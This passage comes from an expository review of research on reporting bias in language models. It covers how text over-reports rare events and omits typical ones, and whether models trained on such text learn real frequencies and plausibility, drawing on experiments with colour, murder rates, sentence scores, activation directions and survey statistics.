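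The simplest version of the argument uses an unrealistic speaker, who picks sentences at random from all those she believes, with equal probability. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. For this speaker:

x entails y if and only if p(x, y) = p(x, x)

A speaker who says x believes it, so she can always repeat it. She can always follow x with y only if y is true whenever x is. Otherwise, some speakers who say x cannot go on to say y, so p(x, y), the probability of saying x and then y, is lower than p(x, x).

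Merrill and colleagues then replaced the random speaker with a Gricean one, who weighs information against effort. In a situation w, she produces a text z with a probability proportional to

exp(α I(z; w) − c(z))

where I(z; w) is the information that z gives a listener about the situation, c(z) is the cost of saying it, such as its length, and α sets how much information counts. Writing "end" for the end of the text, the main theorem is:

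x entails y if and only if p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

Each side compares saying y with stopping. On the right, the speaker has already said y, so repeating it conveys nothing and the ratio depends only on the effort each option takes. If the left side has the same value, saying y after x also conveys nothing, so the listener had already learned it from x.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The model must match the distribution of text exactly. The text must come from speakers who gain nothing by repeating themselves, because their listeners take in everything the first time, and who choose their words according to what they believe, even if those beliefs are false.

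Counting sentences in real text instead of using a perfect model would take an impractical amount of data. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences would require about ten billion sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A trained model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but people so rarely repeat a sentence immediately that a bad estimate of p(y, y), the probability of saying y twice in a row, barely affects the training loss. The test did separate entailed pairs from others fairly well in a simulation with an artificial language and only three possible situations.

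The theorem can't be used to infer how often an event happens, which is an important gap for rare events. Its proof works for any mixture of situations among the speakers, as long as none has zero probability, so the equation would still hold in a collection where almost every writer had survived a plane crash. A perfect model of that text would contain the information that a crashed plane is a damaged plane, but the theorem doesn't show how to recover the real crash rate from it.

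### The test on real language models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on actual models. They took four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment, and built five smaller sets for particular constructions, such as "and" and "or", numbers, and passives. They computed the probabilities with the smallest and largest models in six families, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. For each pair they calculated the log of the left side of the theorem's equation minus the log of the right side. In theory the result should be near zero for entailed pairs and higher for the rest.

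On all four large collections, the score distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance, but entailed pairs scored higher, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Models that were better at predicting text generally showed this reversed pattern more strongly, and it remained when the researchers removed contradictory pairs. The original prediction held for "and" and "or", and mostly for numbers. That makes some sense, since "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", and hardly anybody would say the second after the first.

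Merrill and colleagues suspected that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. They searched six kinds of text, including books, news and restaurant reviews, for sentences that followed logically from the five sentences before them. They kept only cases where two automatic classifiers agreed, then removed mistakes by hand. The share of sentences that remained ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a news collection. They roughly calculated that a speaker who avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 22,000 sentences.

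About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, as when a reviewer complained that his beer came with a lemon and then insisted it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer calling some oysters disappointing after listing their faults.

Merrill and colleagues considered whether the reversal occurs because speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, repeating the first sentence several times before the test should have restored the predicted direction, but it didn't. They then suggest that the first sentence often explains the second and makes it easier to take in, so people like to say the two together. This could produce the reversal, but they present the account as preliminary, and it doesn't yet predict which constructions will reverse. They also concede that the models may have estimated some of the probabilities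 badly.

The original theorem also has an erratum, which is a problem for anyone hoping to learn about rare events this way. A pair can also score near zero if the second sentence almost contradicts the first. Even for an ideal model, the score can fail to distinguish a statement that is certain from one that is nearly impossible. Because of this and the reversal, interpreting a low probability still requires knowing what writers usually do in that kind of sentence, which means knowing something about r.

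### The colour of bananas

Colour offers a more direct test of whether models learn what writers omit, because people can say what colour things are. For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. The researchers compared the ratings with counts from Google's collection of digitised books, where "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana".

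Researchers divided objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be any colour, such as cars. If writers omit what readers expect, they should mention the colour of a carrot less often than the colour of a car. In Google Books, a colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, compared with 9.7% for objects with a few and 20.3% for objects that can be any colour.

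Paik and colleagues then tested fourteen models trained only on text, using sentences such as "Most bananas are ___." On average, the models' colour rankings correlated more strongly with the text counts (about 0.63) than with the human ratings (0.40 to 0.43). For single-colour objects, the best model picked the typical colour 42.9% of the time, slightly less than the 43.9% achieved by choosing the colour that most often preceded the object's name in the books. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

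A year later, results from much larger models contradicted part of that conclusion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion adjustable weights, on the colours of the same objects. The prompt first listed five other objects with their typical colours. On single-colour objects, the largest GPT-3 model was right 82.3% of the time and PaLM 80.8%. The researchers examined ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, which was calling picnic baskets red. Most of the others were arguable, such as calling mangoes yellow when the official answer was orange.

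Without the five examples, PaLM's accuracy on these objects fell to 53.0% and GPT-3's to 71.2%. Across all 521 objects, PaLM's rankings without the examples correlated at 0.66 with the text counts and 0.46 with people's ratings. With the examples, they correlated at 0.60 with the text counts and 0.66 with people's ratings. Five facts about other objects can't have taught PaLM the colour of a banana, so it must already have learned much about typical colours from its training text. The examples presumably made clear that the question was about what is typical rather than what people write. So the same model could reproduce reporting bias or largely avoid it, depending on the prompt.

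Liu and colleagues also changed one word of the prompt. GPT-3 chose the typical colour 55.5% of the time after "most", 22.5% after "few" and 14.0% after "no", which suggests that it was sensitive to whether a sentence was about the rule or the exception. They acknowledge that the models may simply have memorised longer passages that state an object's colour outright, which their counts of two- and three-word phrases would have missed. The counts also came from digitised books, whereas the models learned from other text as well.

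Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments several times. Still, the experiments showed that biased counts need not lead to biased answers, at least for large models and the colours of familiar things.

### Attributes that depart from a norm

Reporting bias also affects which facts writers mention about people. A caption may describe a white child as "a little girl" and an Asian child as "an Asian girl", because the writer treats being white as the default. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez point out that "a girl" fits both children, so a reader can't use that phrase to work out the proportion of each group.

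In a collection of 20 billion words of online news, groups with a larger share of the US population generally got more mentions, but not in proportion to their size. Writers put "Black" before "person" twice as often as "white", even though the United States has far more white residents.

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez created MARB, a dataset of 28,500 passages from the Web that contain "a person", "a woman" or "a man". Researchers insert a descriptor of race, queerness or disability and measure how much less expected the passage becomes for a model. They tested the race descriptors on three models and the queerness descriptors on three others. In general, descriptors made passages less expected, but the effect was smaller for women than for men, and "Asian woman" was especially expected.

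Other results fit less well with the idea that writers mention only departures from the norm. On average, "white" and "black" were less surprising to the models than the other racial terms, although "white" should be the term writers most often omit. Neither "transgender" nor "cisgender" came out as the default. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that public debate has made both members of such pairs common in text, since people have to name a norm to argue about it.

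### From properties to events

The colour results give some reason to expect that models can learn which events are normal. Text contains many indirect clues that bananas are yellow, and similar clues that planes land, in timetables, accounts of holidays and complaints about lost luggage. A large model that learned to rate yellow as more likely than green, even though text mentions green bananas more often, could plausibly learn to rate landing as more likely than crashing.

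Estimating how rare a crash is would be much harder than naming a banana's typical colour. To name the colour, a model only has to rank yellow first. It would rank landing above crashing whether planes crashed once in a thousand flights or once in ten million, but most decisions about risk depend on the difference between those two rates. The colour ratings couldn't have tested such fine differences, because the crowd workers used a scale from 1 to 5.

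An object's colour is also fairly stable, so thousands of writers describe the same fact and their clues accumulate. The frequency of an event depends on the place, the period and the circumstances. A floor that is normally safe may collapse when sixty people dance on it, for example. Frequency is also harder to observe than colour, since looking at a floor doesn't show how often floors collapse. Writers may not know how often an event happens, so even a model that perfectly recovered everything they took for granted could reproduce their mistakes. Liu and colleagues thought it premature to generalise from colour even to other kinds of visual reasoning, and rare events are less like colour than those are.

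## The probabilities models give to sentences about rare events

Shwartz and Choi tested whether language models correct the reporting bias in text or reproduce it. They repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murdering and breathing, using model scores instead of word counts. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word from the words before it. All three were standard research tools in 2020, but developers have long since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The method still matters because researchers continue to infer what a model has learned about the world from the probabilities it gives to words, and that inference can fail with any model.

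### Murdering and breathing again

BERT and RoBERTa filled the blank in "The person is ___", "The person ___", "People are ___" and "All people ___", and GPT-2 continued prompts such as "The person is". For each word, Shwartz and Choi took the highest score from any template. They pooled related words, so "inhale" and "exhale" count as breathing. They also estimated from American statistics how often each action happens in an average lifetime. For example, a person breathes 23,040 times a day, and one death in 229 is a murder. To compare the sources, they converted the lifetime counts, the Google word counts and the models' scores into shares of a total.

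| Action | Real share | Share in Google's text | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.53 | 0.092 | 0.17 | 0.0087 | 0.0057 |
| Breathing | 0.24 | 0.0035 | 0.020 | 0.0081 | 0.00029 |
| Eating | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.0015 |
| Dying | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.155 | 0.037 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| Being arrested | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.051 | 0.0052 | 0.099 | 0.0025 |
| Being murdered | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.0013 |

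Being murdered has a real share of 1.6 × 10⁻¹² but a share of 0.030 in Google's text. RoBERTa's score is 0.079, more than two and a half times the text share, while GPT-2's is 0.0013, far below it. By Shwartz and Choi's figures, eight events in their full table happen less than once in an average lifetime. RoBERTa's score is above the text share for all eight, BERT's for five and GPT-2's for none.

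Shwartz and Choi concluded that models amplify the over-reporting of rare events. Their table supports this for RoBERTa and partly for BERT. GPT-2's low scores don't mean that it corrected the bias, because the published rows add up to only 4% of its total. Most of the rest presumably went to talking, which Shwartz and Choi scored but left out of the table. Among the actions they did list, murder makes up almost the same share of GPT-2's score (3.2%) as of the text (3.4%).

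To summarise how far each source was from reality, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(e) ln [p(e) / q(e)]

Here p(e) is the real share of action e, and q(e) is its share in the text or in the model's scores. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more. It was 2.94 for the Google counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models appeared to be further from the real shares than simple word counts were.

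Rare events have very little effect on this ranking, because the formula multiplies each term by the real share, and thinking, breathing and blinking make up 89% of the real total. Murder's term for RoBERTa is only about −4 × 10⁻¹¹. The models did badly on this measure mainly because they gave low scores to things people do all day. The figure for BERT also looks wrong. Applying the formula to the published table roughly reproduces the values for RoBERTa and GPT-2 but gives about 1.7 for BERT, which would put BERT closer to reality than the Google counts are.

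Some of the real shares don't match their stated lifetime counts either. The table lists 0.01 rapes per lifetime, but the share next to it fits 0.1, as do the cited percentages. It gives 7,000 abandoned babies among 4 million births as 0.000175, a tenth of the correct figure. The counts for injuries and arrests look like yearly rates, so the lifetime figures should be almost 80 times higher. These errors are negligible when a model's score is billions of times the real share, but they do affect comparisons between rare events.

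Comparing murder with dying is more useful than looking at murder's share alone, which is tiny in reality mostly because people breathe and think so often. In reality there is one murder for every 229 deaths. Murder's share is about a fifth of dying's share in Google's text, about a tenth for GPT-2, and nearly half for RoBERTa. BERT scored murder higher than dying.

Even these ratios exaggerate the distortion, because Shwartz and Choi counted "killed" as a word for murder, and accidents kill people too. By their figures, murders and accidents together cause about 4% of deaths. Measured against that, the factor of exaggeration is about 5 for the text, 2 for GPT-2, 12 for RoBERTa and 35 for BERT. These factors are rough, but they are more plausible than the table's factor of 49 billion for RoBERTa.

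The experiment couldn't show whether BERT and RoBERTa amplified the bias in their own training text, because the comparison text was Google's and none of the three models learned from it. Shwartz and Choi point out that BERT learned partly from Wikipedia, which has many entries on important people who are dead. A model that matched such text perfectly could still score higher than the Google counts.

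### A faucet, a fire and a parking ticket

Shwartz and Choi also used models to continue short descriptions of events, each followed by "As a result,". After "The man turned on the faucet", an early GPT model generated text about water running in a steady stream. The smallest GPT-2 generated "the fire broke out", and one continuation from the largest GPT-2 described the man's blood spraying everywhere.

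The fire and the blood are weaker evidence than they seem, because both came from methods that choose words partly at random and so occasionally produce endings to which the model gives a low probability. Shwartz and Choi also used beam search, which looks for the continuation with the highest total probability. With beam search, the largest GPT-2 wrote that water gushed out of the sink. But after "The man received a parking ticket", both versions of GPT-2 wrote that he was arrested. This is better evidence of inflation by over-reporting, at least in these models' output, because an arrest was close to their most probable continuation.

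The faucet and the parking ticket come from COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a set of questions that describe an event and offer two possible causes or effects. In one, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the options are that she loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl. Shwartz and Choi joined each option to the event with words such as "so" and "as a result", and counted the more probable text as the model's answer. The best model, the largest GPT-2, was right 61% of the time. Always choosing the position, first or second, that was more often correct would have scored 55%. The larger of two versions of XLNet scored 43%.

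Shwartz and Choi then added the disconfirmed expectations that Gordon and Van Durme had recommended, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". This made the results slightly worse for four of the five models, while the smallest GPT-2 improved from 58% to 59%. One reason was that the models barely responded to "not". For example, one model gave a high score to a text in which a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. The words "onions" and "water" are related, but the text makes no sense because running out of onions wouldn't make his eyes water. So even if text contains clues to what is normal, these models couldn't use this one, at least when tested through sentence scores.

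### What a high score for "killed" means

If a language model gives "killed" a high probability as the next word after "The person is", we can't tell from that probability whether the model has learned the true murder rate or a wildly inflated one. We would expect a high probability in both cases, as long as the model has learned to predict text, because people write about killing more often than about breathing. Even an actuary who knows the murder rate exactly should guess "killed" before "breathing" if she also knows what people write.

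The template "The person ___" makes this worse. Writers tend to say "the person" when they don't know who somebody is, as in a police report, or when they are laying down a rule. A sentence that begins this way probably describes an incident. "All people ___" suits general truths, such as that people breathe or die, but Shwartz and Choi took the highest score from any template, so their results mix general truths with reports about individuals. They acknowledge that the scores are not frequencies or probabilities of events. They tested the scores because other researchers often used them to measure plausibility, and the experiment is a good argument against doing that.

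These probabilities are still evidence about what a model will write. If a model gives "killed" a high probability in an unfinished story, people in its stories will be killed too often, and a reader who learns about the world from those stories could pick up the distortion. This is a form of inflation by over-reporting. To show that the model would also overstate the murder rate, researchers would have to run a different experiment in which they ask it for an estimate.

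A low score is equally ambiguous, since it can mean that an event is rare or only that writers leave it out.

### Rare sentences and rare events

A model would amplify the bias in its training text if it gave sentences about rare events more probability than their share of that text. This is hard to check directly because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided the problem by making an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly.

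They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the Web, then treated whatever this model produced as the language. They drew a million sentences from it, trained new models on them, and tested those models on 500,000 fresh sentences. For a sentence x, the error is:

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

where p_L(x) is the true probability in the artificial language and p_M(x) is the new model's estimate. With natural logarithms, an error of −2.3 means that the model gives the sentence a tenth of its true probability.

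The new models underestimated the probabilities of most test sentences. This was partly a mathematical certainty, because any imperfect model underestimates on average. Over sentences drawn from the language, a model's average error in log probability equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the language and the model, which is positive unless the two match exactly.

The variation in the error is more interesting because it doesn't follow from the mathematics. The error grew faster than in proportion to a sentence's rarity. LeBrun and colleagues plot its size as curves and give no single figure. It fell to about zero after five passes through the data for sentences the model had trained on, but never did for new sentences. Increasing the training data from one million to 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

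LeBrun and colleagues wanted to find out where the probability missing from unusual but well-formed sentences had gone, so they damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing up to 30 words or parts of words. The model gave too much probability to the badly damaged, nonsensical ones.

A rare sentence doesn't necessarily describe a rare event, so results about rare sentences don't by themselves show that language models underestimate rare events. In one sentence from the artificial language, somebody says "we're very excited to have the opportunity to help them". Such statements are common in the news, but the full sentence has a probability of about one in six trillion because there are so many other ways to say the same thing. "The plane crashed" is a fairly common sentence about a rare event. A sentence can be rare because it is long, oddly worded or about an unusual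 subject, and LeBrun and colleagues didn't separate these causes.

If a model underestimates the probability of every unusual wording, it will underestimate unusual descriptions of crashes and of landings alike. Which event it underestimates more depends on how varied the descriptions of each are. A warning that sixty dancers may be too many for the joists is a rare sentence, so these results give a slight reason to expect models to produce it too rarely. The same reason applies to any equally rare sentence, whatever its subject.

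LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one. Its sentences also came from a model of the same type as most of the models they tested, which should have made the task easier.

### The unlikely and the impossible

To treat a possibility as negligible sensibly, a model has to distinguish it from an impossibility, because evidence can make a negligible possibility worth considering. For example, a sagging board is a reason to consider whether the floor will collapse, but no evidence should make anyone consider whether the floor will turn into a number.

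*Event knowledge in large language models* tested this distinction with pairs of sentences. In some pairs, one event was possible and the other impossible, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, one was likely and the other unlikely but possible, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The two sentences in each of these pairs contain the same words, so a difference in their scores can't come from word frequency. A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher score, and the researchers compared the results with people's average ratings of plausibility.

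| | Possible over impossible | Likely over unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the models had learned something about both distinctions, but they were much better at recognising impossible events than unlikely ones. Larger models did better on the unlikely events. MPT, the largest of the five with 30 billion weights, was still 11 percentage points behind people.

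The over-reporting of unlikely events could explain the gap, because it would make text misleading about unlikely events, such as a boy tutoring a nanny, but not about impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, which would have required comparing unlikely events that make good stories with unlikely events that people rarely report. Some of the errors may have simpler causes. Most of the models failed on a sentence about a milliner who adorned a fedora, perhaps because "milliner" is a rare word, and on one about a lion that chased a "tour-guide", perhaps because of the hyphen.

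The models' scores were fairly informative within a pair but nearly useless as a measure of plausibility across pairs. With ratings and scores both put on a scale from 0 to 1, people rated possible events 0.78 higher than impossible ones on average, while the models' scores differed by only 0.19. For likely and unlikely events, the differences were 0.38 for people and 0.06 for the models.

Wording affected the models' scores far more than people's ratings. When the researchers replaced "The teacher bought the laptop" with "The instructor purchased the computer", and made similar changes to other sentences, people's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56. Such changes in wording don't make an event less likely, so a ranking of dangers by sentence score would partly reflect word choice.

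### Chilling a drink with snow

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) used a finer set of categories in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 sentence openings and gave each one several endings. For example, an opening about chilling a drink could end with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). Inconceivable events make no sense even in an imaginary world. Fifty people rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable.

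Hu and colleagues then measured how unexpected each ending was for five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. On average, every model put the four categories in the right order. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not reliably separate them, so the models must have learned more than how often particular words occur together. During training, another model, OLMo, distinguished impossible from inconceivable endings before it distinguished improbable from impossible ones.

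Models gave probable endings higher scores than improbable ones, so Hu and colleagues suggest that modern models can overcome reporting bias to some extent. Shwartz and Choi had concluded the same about ordinary events that text leaves out, though not about rare ones. But the improbable events that Hu and colleagues used are odd household events, such as washing one's hair with detergent or smashing a pumpkin with a boulder. Newspapers don't report those, so text should under-report or omit them. The experiment therefore tested events that text was unlikely to over-report, and a low score for washing hair with detergent doesn't show that a model would give a low score to a murder.

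The events classed as improbable were also not very unlikely. Their average rating was 45.6, near the middle of the scale, and one example was baking a cake in an air fryer, which plenty of people do. An overloaded floor or a plane crash belongs much closer to zero, where people's ratings and the models' scores agreed less well. People rated nearly all impossible and inconceivable events close to zero, while the models' scores for them varied widely.

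### Parking tickets from a brake

The models did well in those experiments partly because the sensible ending usually fits the topic, as "ice" fits cold drinks better than "yesterday" does. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated whether an ending makes sense from whether it fits the topic, using sentences from earlier studies of human readers. In some of these, the impossible ending fits the topic better than the possible one. For example, "brake" is more closely related to cars than "explorer" is, but a brake can't give a car a parking ticket, while an explorer could, though it would be strange.

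They tested 35 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, after pre-training but before any further training. The English sentences came in sets like this one:

| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
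| stamp | no | no | no |

The models usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than either impossible ending, although they ranked "medication" above "doctor" more often than they did "stamp". When the choice was between "guest" and "medication", every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The same happened in Mandarin.

Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, through their training. Performance generally improved on the other comparisons, but it never rose above chance on "guest" against "medication", and if anything the larger models got worse.

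Reporting bias can't directly explain this failure, since hardly anybody has written about a cure discovered by a guest or by a medication. With little text to learn from in either case, the models seem to have relied on whether the last word fit the topic. Michaelov and colleagues point out that this is normally a good way to predict text, because people tend to stay on topic.

A model's tendency to stay on topic could still contribute to dismissal by omission. Many remote dangers have little connection to the words usually used in the situations where they arise. Joists are off topic in a conversation about food and music, as an explorer is in a sentence about parking tickets. A model that stays on topic would be unlikely to mention joists, however well it had learned the facts about floors. This is a guess about what models write unprompted, which Michaelov and colleagues didn't study.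 Their experiment also covered only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living thing can do, and used just 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison.

### Plausibility inside the model

A language model turns each passage into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a probability for the next word. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the difference between possible and impossible events in those activations instead of the final probabilities.

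They ran a model on two versions of a sentence, one probable and one impossible, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They subtracted the impossible version's activations from the probable version's, did the same for many pairs, and averaged the results to get a direction in activation space that points from impossible towards probable. To classify a new pair, they measured how far each sentence lay along that direction and took the one further along to be the probable event. They computed a separate direction for each pair of categories from the sentences in *Shades of Zero*, then tested the directions on other researchers' sentences.

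In models with at least 2 billion weights, these directions classified the new pairs at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. They also worked on sentences like those about the parking ticket, where sentence probability was systematically misleading. In smaller models the results were mixed, and sentence probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

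This doesn't contradict Michaelov and colleagues, because a model can represent how plausible an event is and still produce a misleading sentence score. The score combines everything that affects the next word, including how well the word suits the subject, how common it is and whether the event makes sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "guest" 2 points for plausibility and 1 for suiting the subject, and gives "medication" 0 and 4. The total is 3 for "guest" and 4 for "medication", so the impossible sentence gets the higher score. The model's activations contain thousands of numbers, so they can represent the two considerations separately, and a researcher who measures only plausibility finds that "guest" scores higher.

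A model might well learn such a representation just by predicting text. After describing something strange, writers often express surprise or explain how it happened. A model that represented the strangeness could predict those sentences better, even if it had given the strange event itself a poor score. A model could likewise give an over-reported event such as "The plane crashed" a high score and still represent crashes as unusual, although Lepori and colleagues didn't test that case.

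Lepori and colleagues found the direction using sentences that people had already labelled, which gave it an advantage over sentence probability. Finding a direction doesn't prove that the model uses it, but they offer some preliminary evidence that it does. They added the directions to a model's activations while it wrote. Gemma 2 normally continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with a tape measure or a ruler. When they pushed it towards the impossible, its continuations included a telescope and a microscope. Other continuations were less clear, and some were fragments.

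The directions also tracked human judgments. Lepori and colleagues used three of them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and compared these predictions with ones based on sentence probability. The figures below are for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights.

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
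|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguished cleaning a road from cleaning a cloud, while the activations came close to people's answers. The activations supplied three numbers for each sentence and sentence probability only one, which makes the comparison a little unfair. But three numbers from random directions did worse than three from the chosen directions, so the extra numbers don't fully explain the difference. The direction from improbable to probable also correlated well with the slider ratings from *Shades of Zero*.

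This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model can represent an event as unlikely but possible, which it must do to treat a remote danger sensibly. It counts against the strongest form of dismissal by omission, in which a model can't tell improbable events from impossible ones. It doesn't show that the model has learned how improbable an event is, because the slider ratings, like the colour ratings, were too coarse to test that.

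## What models answer when asked how common something is

A model can estimate how common an event is in two ways. It can repeat a figure from its training text, such as a murder rate from an official report, or it can combine many separate accounts of the event, none of which gives a rate, into an estimate.

Reporting bias affects these two routes very differently. If a thousand articles repeat that a city has 5 murders per 100,000 residents a year, a model that learns the figure should answer 5, however many stories about murders are in its training data. Repetition only makes the figure easier to learn. The bias can still distort the answer somewhat, because writers choose which statistics to quote and may prefer the worst year or district. For some dangers, such as overloaded floors in old flats, there may be no published rate to quote.

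When a model combines separate accounts to estimate how common something is, its estimate directly reflects how often that thing is reported. If the model only counted mentions, it could give a higher death toll for a rare but heavily reported cause of death than for a common one that gets little coverage.

A model's answer can also reflect both a recalled statistic and how often the event appears in its training text. For example, a model might recall a national murder rate and then raise it for a particular city because it learned from so many stories about murders there. Readers usually can't tell from the answer alone how the model reached it.

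### Learning the bias of a coin

Over-reporting can inflate models' estimates through tallying only if models can tally. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with imaginary coins in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short pieces of code that flipped a named coin and showed whether it landed heads or tails. They then asked the models about the coin's probability of heads, which none of the training documents had stated.

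In one test, a model had to tell whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that this takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering a handful of them. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave the answer 0.8 a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. The researchers could tell from that probability alone which coin had been used to train 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

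When the researchers put up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, it essentially failed the coin task. They argue that the fine-tuned models therefore probably learned the coin's bias during training, rather than working it out from remembered flips when asked. So a model can learn a frequency from examples even if nobody states it, which it must be able to do for over-reporting to inflate its estimates.

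The training text in this experiment had no reporting bias, because it recorded heads as reliably as tails. If a coin were fair but each head were four times as likely to be recorded as each tail, heads would make up 80% of the recorded flips, and a model that learned perfectly from them would output a 0.8 probability of heads.

The experiment also provides little evidence about small probabilities, which take far more data to learn. By the same kind of calculation, distinguishing a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 takes about 19,000 observations, and distinguishing one in a million from one in two million takes about 19 million. Nearly all of those observations would be occasions when the event didn't happen, which people seldom write about.

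### Ten datasets and 169 tasks

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested what models have learned about real frequencies. It used ten large datasets about the US population, on subjects such as income, health, drug use, education and arrests. In 75 simpler tasks, the model had to match how one characteristic varies with another, such as marijuana use with age. In 94 harder tasks, it had to match how a characteristic varies with two to five others, such as diabetes with age, sex and income.

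In the main experiment, Plečko and colleagues asked about an individual instead of asking for a rate. One question was whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, with "yes" labelled A and "no" labelled B. They measured the probability the model gave each letter as the next token. In their example, A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.03, and the remaining probability goes to tokens that aren't answers. Between the two answers, the model's probability for "yes" is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Models sometimes favour a letter because of its position, so the researchers averaged over different orders of the options.

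To score a task, they added up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the real ones, averaged over the groups in the population. Calling this total D:

score = 100 × max(1 − D(model) / D(baseline), 0)

The baseline is a guess that requires no knowledge of the probabilities, such as giving every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline is either that guess or a probability of 100% for the more common answer, whichever is closer to the truth. A model gets the full 100 points if sampling error in the survey could explain the remaining difference.

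Suppose 10% of some group have used a drug. Always answering "no" is off by 0.10 on each of the two answers, so its D is 0.20. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 25% has a D of 0.30 and scores zero. A model that gives it 5% and one that gives it 15% both score 50, so the score doesn't show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low.

This measure also suits surveys better than unlikely dangers, because it uses absolute differences in probability. If one of several possible answers is rare enough, a model could give it a hundred times its real probability and its score would barely drop. Plečko and colleagues chose absolute differences partly to avoid sensitivity to low-probability events.

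Among twelve tested models with publicly available weights, the best average was 22 out of 100 on the simpler tasks and 17 on the harder ones, so the models did only slightly better than uninformed guessing.

The models scored best on the data on arrests, university degrees and occupations, and on the census data on education, work and income. Government agencies publish the tables the researchers used for the first three datasets, so the models may have seen them in training and recalled the figures, as Plečko and colleagues suggest. Tables that combine several characteristics are much harder to find online, which could help explain the lower scores on the harder tasks.

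This is reasonable evidence that recall works better than tallying, but there is another possible explanation. Some of those questions were about the share of men and women in an occupation, which the models could have learned without seeing a table, from ordinary text in which writers call a nurse "she" or a plumber "he".

### Asking for the probability outright

The form of the question may partly explain the low scores. As with Wagner and Abend's coin, the best answer about one unknown person is the more likely one. A model that had correctly learned that a quarter of some group used marijuana could still put nearly all its probability on "no".

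Plečko and colleagues therefore also asked models for the probability directly on the 94 harder tasks. The model chose among 22 options, which were exactly 0%, exactly 100% and the five-percentage-point ranges in between. The researchers took the middle of the chosen range as the model's estimate. Average scores rose from 17 to 33 for Phi-4, from 13 to 33 for Gemma 3 and from 7 to 27 for the larger of two Llama 3 models, but fell for the smaller one.

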